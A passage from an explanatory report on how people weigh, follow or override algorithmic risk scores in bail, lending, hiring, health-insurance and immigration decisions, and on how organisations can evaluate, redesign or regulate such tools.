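The researchers recruited 2,140 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half worked on bail cases. The rest worked on government home-improvement loans, which involve weighing the risk of default against the benefit to low-income applicants. In each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated risk and the others made decisions. Half of each group saw the tool's prediction, which was a percentage with no recommended action.

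For every defendant or applicant, Green and Chen averaged the estimates and used the result as a stand-in for what the deciders believed. They did this separately for people who saw the tool and people who didn't. If the tool changes only beliefs, participants should reject an applicant whom they see as a 30 percent risk equally often with and without it. The fitted rates were different:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no tool | Detained, with tool | Loan rejected, no tool | Loan rejected, with tool |
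|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the bail task, the tool made participants more lenient at low perceived risk and harsher at high perceived risk. In the loan task, it made them more cautious at every level.

The tool improved the quality of predictions from 0.72 to 0.75 for bail and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rejection rate for loans barely changed, from 22.1 to 23.1 percent, although one would expect many more approvals because the average estimate of an applicant's risk of default fell from 38.5 to 24.3 percent.

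Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if only beliefs had changed. The loan rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9 percent. With the change in weight, it was 23.2 percent, so that change led to 8.3 fewer loans per 100 applications. In the bail simulation, the change in weight widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. But it also reduced detention, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants. A court might welcome that change if it cared mainly about the number of people in jail, but not if it cared mainly about the racial gap.

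The participants didn't seem to notice this. Afterwards, Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among four aims a judge or loan officer might have. The answers were about the same whether or not people had seen the tool. Those who had seen it even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

### How far to trust the experiment

The method assumes that one group's estimates match another group's beliefs, which is doubtful in the loan task. Without the tool, people put the average risk of default at 38.5 percent, but only 15.3 percent of the applicants in the sample had defaulted. The people who made the loan decisions were not asked for a percentage, and they may already have had a more realistic view. If so, the tool would have changed their beliefs less, and rejections could have stayed level without any change in the weight they gave to risk.

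Green and Chen reply that almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were more likely to be rejected when deciders saw the tool. They find it implausible that the tool moved the two groups' beliefs in opposite directions. But if the deciders started with lower estimates, the tool would have raised some estimates and lowered others, which could produce the same split.

Greater confidence could also explain the pattern in the bail task, since people who trust their estimates more will act on them more firmly. Green and Chen reject this explanation because it doesn't fit the loan results and because participants who saw the tool didn't report more confidence. Doubts about the loan results weaken the first reason. Under either explanation, perceived risk has more influence on decisions in the bail task.

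The participants were also not judges or loan officers. They spent about 19 minutes on the task for $3 (up to $4 for those who made predictions), and their answers didn't affect whether anyone was jailed or got a loan for home repairs. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals were susceptible to framing in much the same way as other people. But Virginia's judges kept treating young defendants leniently despite their high risk scores, so the scores did not displace that aim. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that those judges also used the scores less over time. A 19-minute experiment can't show whether a change in how people weigh their aims would fade in the same way. It gives an organisation good reason to test for such a change among its own staff, but it can't be used to estimate how large the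 change would be.

### Kentucky's recommendations

Green and Chen's tool gave a score but no advice. Many real tools give both at once, so researchers usually can't separate their effects. Kentucky is an exception because judges there could already learn the risk levels when a 2011 law added recommendations for low- and moderate-risk cases, and the law didn't change how risk was calculated.

Albright first compares low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones. After the law, the rate of lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose from a base of 31 percent, by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, where the rate hardly changed. So Kentucky's judges don't seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a reason to be harsher, whereas Virginia's judges apparently did.

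The 15 points may include other effects of the law, which also required judges to consider the risk level. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright measures how sharply the use of lenient bail rises at the two boundaries between risk levels, before and after the law.

| Boundary | What a lower score changes after the law | Rise before the law | Rise after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
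| From 14 to 13 points | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| From 6 to 5 points | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the upper boundary, two things besides the recommendation contribute to the rise. The label changes from "high" to "moderate", and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction drops from about 60 to 40 percent. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the pre-law rise removes their effect and leaves 6.2 points.

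That figure is still too high if some judges started to use risk levels only when the law required it. We can check this at the lower boundary, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label's effect there was 80 percent as large before the law as after it (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation alone at between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent. Most defendants just below the cutoff still didn't receive lenient bail.

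The lower end of that range is sensitive to the 80 percent figure, which is based on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower end at about zero.

Another of Albright's tests avoids this problem. It looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero points, whom any judge could recognise as low-risk without a label. The share of them given lenient bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. Albright also cites Hausman (2024), who found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities' tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the recommendation may not account for the whole fall.

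### Why judges might follow advice that tells them nothing new

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation for release lets judges share the blame for a mistake, but the evidence for this is anecdotal. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. Several judges in Virginia said that low scores on the state's sex-offender tool gave them similar protection from blame.

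Other explanations would also fit the Kentucky results:

- Deference: judges may accept that the legislature is entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, whether or not they fear blame.
- Effort: overriding the recommendation means giving a reason, however brief, so following it is slightly easier.
- Information: the levels rank defendants without giving a probability, so a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants may suggest that "moderate" means a fairly small chance of misconduct. This is less plausible for people with no points, whom judges already knew to be low-risk.

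Albright's tests show that the recommendation did more than repeat the risk level, but they can't distinguish fear of blame from deference or effort. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the mechanism more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which would also cover effort.

### The recommendation as a reference point

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who wants the same results as the tool's designer but finds a mistake more painful if it went against the advice. One reason could be that such mistakes attract audits or lawsuits. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The recommended action becomes the reference point, so getting a worse result than it would have produced counts as a loss.

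Suppose a mistaken release is three times as bad as a needless detention, so we assign them harms of 3 and 1. If a defendant has a probability p of misconduct, the expected harm is 3p from release and 1 − p from detention. These are equal at p = 25 percent, so the judge should release anyone below that. Now suppose the judge counts losses double, so any mistake made against the advice weighs twice as much.

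| | No advice | Advice to release | Advice to detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt cost of a mistaken release | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt cost of a needless detention | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge releases people up to a risk of | 25% | 40% | 14% |

These percentages are the judge's beliefs after taking the recommendation into account, so the differences between the columns come from weight alone. When this judge estimates a person's risk at between 14 and 40 percent, she follows the tool's recommendation. What she learns in the courtroom affects the decision only if it moves her estimate outside that range.

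As a result, advice can be worse than no advice. For example, a judge might face 50 defendants with a 20 percent risk and 50 with a 30 percent risk. She can tell the two groups apart, but the tool can't. Without advice, she releases the first group and detains the second, for an expected loss of 65 (30 from the releases and 35 from the detentions). With advice, she follows it in every case, and the expected loss is 75 whatever the tool recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can happen, but their paper doesn't measure how often it does.

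The same shift can also be useful. If the judge initially treated a mistaken release as nine times as bad as a needless detention, she would release only people whose risk was below 10 percent. Advice to release would raise her limit to 18 percent, closer to the 25 percent the designer wants. Kentucky's legislature hoped for a change in that direction.

In the table, advice to release raises the perceived cost of needless detention. In Albright's explanation, it lowers the perceived cost of a mistaken release. Halving that cost from 3 to 1.5 also gives a limit of 40 percent, because only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can't tell from decisions alone which cost has changed.

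McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for every override, whether or not the override turns out to be a mistake. Examples could include the effort of giving a reason or an agreement target set by a manager. Under a fixed penalty, people may follow advice even when they are certain it is wrong. People who fear only the consequences of a mistake will override such advice. An evaluator can look for this difference in cases where the tool has made an obvious error.

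### What to collect

An organisation needs risk estimates to find out whether a score changed someone's beliefs or priorities. Provisional decisions are useful for measuring compliance, but they don't show this. The organisation can adapt Green and Chen's design by giving old case files to its own staff. Some estimate risk and others make decisions, and a random half of each group sees the score. If decision rates at the same estimated risk differ between staff who see the score and staff who don't, the score has probably changed the weight that staff give to risk. However, staff aren't blamed for mistakes in an exercise, so this design may miss effects that depend on blame.

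To test the recommendation, the evaluator needs another group, which sees the score without any advice. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can compare decisions before and after a change of cutoff, because some cases will have the same score as before but different advice. The evaluator should record everything else that changed on the same date, such as a new duty to consider the score.

Cases in which the tool is present but gives no recommendation are not a safe substitute for cases decided without the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish between the decisions a person makes in these two situations. A judge who knows that the tool recommends release for most people may infer something about a defendant from the lack of a recommendation.

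The design of a trial can also affect its results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a tool as depending partly on the experiment's design. Someone who sees a score in one case out of ten may treat it differently from someone who sees one in every case, so the evaluator should record how often each person saw a score.

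In ordinary work, the following records can reveal a change in priorities:

- How often case notes mention aims that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's job or children, before and after staff start to see it.
- Results for those aims, such as the number of loans to low-income applicants or the detention rate for each racial group.
- Which mistakes lead to a review. If managers investigate bad outcomes only after overrides, staff have a reason to follow the advice even when they doubt it.

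Asking staff whether their priorities have changed is a poor substitute for these measurements, because Green and Chen's participants noticed so little. The evaluator should also repeat the measurements after several months, in case staff pay less attention to the score as they get used to it.

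## Choosing what to change

The right change depends on why people override the algorithm, so two organisations with the same override rate can need opposite changes. Suppose doctors override a tool in 30 percent of cases. Pressing them to agree will harm patients if they override it because they have information it lacks, whereas helping them to use it may do some good if they override it because nobody has explained what it predicts.

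| What the evaluation found | What to change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides improve results, judged by the target | Nothing | A good average can hide harmful overrides |
| Staff pass over sound advice because they don't see, understand or trust it | Raise compliance | Staff may follow the bad advice too |
| Overrides do harm in one type of case, or a few people make most of the harmful ones | Limit those overrides | Staff may find a way round the limit |
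| Staff make mistakes that better-aimed advice could correct | Redesign the recommendations | Staff may not react as the designer expects |
| The score predicts a poor proxy | Change what it predicts | A better outcome may be rare or slow to appear |
| Staff add nothing to the tool's decisions, and the law allows automation | Automate | The tool may have depended on corrections that nobody recorded |

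An organisation should check what the score predicts before it considers the other changes, because it can't judge overrides against the wrong outcome.

### Keeping or limiting discretion

Letting staff use their own judgment can be right even when they rarely follow the score. In the Colorado trial, social workers investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children about equally often, yet the children seem to have fared better when the workers could see the score. Requiring the workers to follow it might have removed that benefit.

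The case for limiting overrides is stronger for the car parts merchants. Their overrides improved results only on growing products, so the retailer could make the tool's recommendations binding for all the others. The weakness of this rule is that a merchant who wants to keep control of a product has a reason to classify it as growing.

Limits on particular people's overrides are harder to justify. The retailer can use thousands of decisions to estimate the effect of overrides on a whole class of products, but it has far fewer decisions for each merchant. Researchers couldn't reliably identify the best bail judges for the same reason.

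A milder limit is to require a supervisor's approval for each override. This makes it easier to agree with the algorithm than to override it, as does requiring staff to explain only their overrides, so supervisors should also review a random sample of decisions that match the advice.

### Raising compliance

More compliance helps when the tool is right in most cases where staff disagree with it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review several ways to encourage compliance. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) tried making revenue more prominent for managers who set prices, because the managers seemed to focus too much on stock and sales.

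Experience alone may not teach people how much to trust an algorithm. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a doctor who decides, with advice from an algorithm, whether to order a biopsy, and who learns whether the advice was right only if the biopsy is done. Even a fully rational doctor may never find out how good the algorithm is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely. An organisation can help by collecting the missing outcomes, for instance by following up patients who did not have a biopsy, and sharing the results with staff.

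These methods give people better reasons to follow good advice, whereas a target for the agreement rate also gives them a reason to follow bad advice.

### The naviHealth dispute

A current lawsuit concerns an alleged target of this kind. naviHealth, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages patients' care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation.

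The claims about staff targets come from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the margin to 1 percent. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, describes an overall target and employees who faced dismissal if they missed it.

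If such a target applied to the total across a caseload, a case manager with 20 patients and an average forecast of 17 days would have 340 projected days, one percent of which is 3.4 days. If one patient needed an extra week, the manager could meet the target only by shortening other patients' stays, regardless of what those patients needed.

STAT reporters Ross and Herman also describe a patient whose insurer refused to pay for more care. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when arguing that the patient no longer qualified. A company spokesperson told the reporters that naviHealth bases its coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

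Patients and their families sued in 2023. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they allege that the company judges care coordinators on how closely they follow nH Predict, and that it disciplines or fires those who deviate. They also cite a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019, when it began using naviHealth, to 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the tool or a staff target caused the rise.

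UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict decides coverage, stating that only physicians can refuse coverage and that they do so without relying on the tool. It says care coordinators, who can approve care but not refuse it, use the tool's forecast to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. Even on this account, the forecast could affect how long people stay, because an earlier review gives the company an earlier chance to end coverage.

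No court has yet decided which account is right. The judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two contract claims to proceed, which depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the coordinators and medical directors. It leaves the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage to be settled later. The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

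Evaluators elsewhere should ask for the same kinds of records. If staff can lose pay or their jobs for disagreeing with a tool, a high agreement rate is poor evidence that they think its advice is sound.

### Designing advice for the people who receive it

Most tools recommend whatever would be best if people always followed the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a tool should give advice only where people make mistakes and will follow it. The hiring experiment described earlier compared four versions of an algorithm, including two that sometimes give no recommendation.

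McLaughlin and Spiess randomly gave each of the 1,083 participants one of these versions or none. Only the participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and only the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76 percent of the time.

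| Version | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Hire | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Don't hire | 28.2% | 80.1% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 25.6% | 81.6% |

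The predictive version is designed for all applicants, and the complementary version is designed for everyone except engineers. Their advice differs only for type E applicants. Most type E applicants are good, but most type E applicants who are not engineers are bad.

The two triage versions give no recommendation for types B and C, where a participant who knows the role can often do better than a single recommendation for everyone. Withholding some recommendations may also make people take the rest more seriously. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when the algorithm sometimes withheld it.

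If participants had followed every recommendation, 76 percent of their decisions would have been right with the predictive version and 72 percent with the complementary version. These figures can be calculated from the share of good applicants of each type. In practice, people did better with the complementary version, because they overrode it for engineers and often followed it for everyone else. Compared with full compliance, their overrides raised the share of right decisions by almost 10 percentage points with the complementary version and by almost nothing with the predictive version. Of the four algorithms, the one with the highest agreement rate led to the worst decisions, so a manager who chose by agreement rate would have picked it.

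Complementary triage was the best design in theory but not clearly the best in practice. A perfectly rational participant using it would have made one mistake in 25 decisions. Actual participants made about five, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of participants using the simpler complementary version. Many participants had trouble understanding the advice, and 376 of the 961 who had an algorithm wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly not significant among the rest.

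#### Finding out where to advise

McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what information their participants had, but a hospital or court never knows this about its staff. For real organisations, they suggest starting with decisions that staff made without the tool. For each type of case, the designer works out whether reversing those decisions would have helped on average. If so, the tool recommends the opposite of what staff did. Otherwise, it makes no recommendation.

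Participants without an algorithm hired 67 percent of the type A applicants, and 43 percent of those hires were bad. If a tool advised against 100 such hires and participants always followed it, they would avoid 43 bad hires but lose 57 good ones. If they followed it in a random half of cases, both numbers would be halved on average, and they would still lose more good hires than bad ones. A cautious designer would therefore have the tool make no recommendation about type A applicants.

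But suppose people accept the advice for 40 percent of the bad applicants and only 20 percent of the good ones. They avoid about 17 bad hires and lose about 11 good ones, so the advice helps. Advice that would do harm if everyone followed it can therefore be worth giving to people who know when to ignore it. The designer has to assume how selective staff will be, because compliance can't be estimated from past decisions made without a tool.

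A trial can remove the need for that assumption. The organisation assigns several sets of recommendations at random and keeps, for each type of case, the recommendation that led to the best results. This works only if people respond to a given recommendation, such as "hire", in the same way whichever set it belongs to. It also takes many more cases than comparing two versions. Where one decision leads to another, adherence-aware optimisation is another option.

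#### Alibaba's boxes

Warehouse workers at Alibaba often rejected the recommended box size, so Sun and colleagues (2022) changed the recommendations instead of pressing workers to follow them. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Sun's team identified orders for which workers were more than 50 percent likely to overrule the recommendation, and adjusted the recommended size for those orders. The rejection rate fell by 19.3 percent, and packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

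The packing time is a more important result than the agreement rate, because a tool could reach 100 percent agreement by recommending whatever it predicted each worker would do anyway. The time saved suggests that the new advice was more useful. A firm that copies this approach should also track the cost of the boxes, because workers who choose larger boxes to save effort may pack faster but at a higher cost to the firm.

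### When new advice changes policy

A redesign can also change an organisation's policy without an announcement. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use when deciding whether to detain or release immigrants. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer a case to a supervisor. On that day, ICE removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

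Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after the change, so a slow shift in the kinds of people ICE arrested is unlikely to explain the drop. Simultaneous changes to the tool's flight-risk scores may account for part of it.

The officers could still override the tool. Hausman reports that before the change they overrode well over half of its recommendations for release but almost none of those for detention. Afterwards they overrode recommendations for detention only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides. An agency can't assume that staff will correct a tool that has become too harsh, especially if they answer to the managers who changed it.

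Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other change of policy. In practice, a software team should not be able to change a cutoff or remove an option without approval from whoever has authority over detention policy. The agency should also publish the date of each change and the reason for it.

### Changing what the score predicts

If the score predicts the wrong outcome, replacing that outcome corrects the error in every case, including those that staff would have missed. Allegheny County did this when it stopped predicting new reports to its hotline. But the better outcome may take years to appear or be too rare to support a good model. And if staff have been using the old score, their decisions have already affected the records the developer will use to build the new one.

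Suppose patients with a certain injury need 21 days of rehabilitation on average, but a hospital's tool forecasts 17. Staff discharge some patients on the forecast date and keep the rest as long as necessary. The developer then retrains the tool on the recorded stays.

| Patients discharged on the forecast date | Average recorded stay | Error after one retraining | Error after three |
|---|---|---|---|
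| None | 21 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 50% | 19 days | 2 days | 0.5 days |
| 75% | 18 days | 3 days | 1.7 days |
| 99% | 17.04 days | 3.96 days | 3.9 days |
| All | 17 days | 4 days | 4 days |

If a share q of patients leave on the forecast date, each retraining multiplies the error by q. The tool improves only because some staff ignore it. Under full compliance it never improves, and it also looks perfect, because every patient leaves on the predicted day. (The sum assumes that staff who override the forecast judge the patient's needs correctly. If they don't, the tool will learn their mistakes instead.)

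Good advice can also distort the data used to retrain a tool. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40 percent chance of a serious infection, and a treatment halves that risk. The tool warns doctors about anyone above 30 percent, and they treat 80 of the 100. About 24 patients become infected: 16 of those treated and 8 of the others. If a developer retrains the tool on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will estimate the risk at 24 percent, which is too low to trigger a warning. If the doctors then stop treating these patients, the infection rate will return to 40 percent.

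To avoid both problems, the organisation can hide the score in a small random sample of cases and give those cases more weight in retraining. If the score is helping people, those in the sample lose that help, so the sample should be no larger than necessary. The developer also needs to know which score staff saw and what they did next. Measuring need separately from the decision is better still, for example by having a clinician who hasn't seen the forecast assess when each patient is ready to leave.

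### Automating the decision

Automation prevents all overrides, both harmful and useful. It is most attractive where staff have no information that the tool lacks and mistakes are easy to detect and reverse. Elsewhere, an organisation may not discover what its staff contributed until after it has automated the decision.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which legal analyst handles each case against a company. In the second half of 2023, an algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts while managers still assigned them to 39 others. The trial covered 1,405 cases. The algorithm accounted for each case's complexity and legal deadline and spread the work evenly.

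Analysts in the managers' group finished about 40 percent of their cases by the end of the year. Automated assignment lowered that share by about 5 percentage points. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100. The estimate without adjustment for case and analyst characteristics is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 9. Fines and appeals did not differ significantly, so the managers' group does not seem to have finished more cases by doing worse work.

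Ferreira and Cermeño León think that managers matched complex cases to experienced analysts, using knowledge that the agency's data did not contain. The algorithm was at a particular disadvantage because the agency had just hired dozens of temporary analysts and drew up many of the lists before it knew who would receive them. But the managers may also have done better in the trial than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, and so perhaps more time to think about each one.

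The same trial also tested a form of advice. In randomly chosen cases, analysts saw suggested completion dates that they were free to ignore. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. The trial did not test letting managers revise the algorithm's assignments. An agency in a similar position should test that before it removes managers from the process.

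An organisation can also automate only the clearest cases, as in the fact-checking study described earlier. It should keep sending a random sample of those cases to staff, so that it notices if the tool starts to fail.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, fully automating an important decision about a person may be unlawful, and human involvement has to be more than a formality. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias.

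As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. An organisation should check the consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts significant decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores but does not grant loans. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led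 lenders to refuse a loan.

The ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A high agreement rate alone should not settle whether it is, because a lender might have made the same decisions without the score. But a manager who orders staff to agree with a tool in 95 percent of cases creates evidence that the organisation draws strongly on it.

Laws of this kind assume that the person overseeing the tool can do the job. Ben Green disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight they call for. He argues that the rules can therefore do harm by making a faulty tool look safe and by shifting the blame for its errors from the agency and the vendor to the staff member who failed to catch them.

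Green's general conclusion is too strong for some settings. Allegheny County's hotline workers often noticed when a fault had made a score too low, and Colorado's social workers seem to have made good use of a score without simply following it. But in both places researchers had to study the staff at work to find this out, which supports Green's proposal to require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

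An agency may struggle to produce that evidence before it has used the tool. It could start by giving its staff old case files, some with deliberate errors in the score, and counting how many of the errors they catch. If they do well, it could ask for approval to run a randomised trial with a fixed end date.
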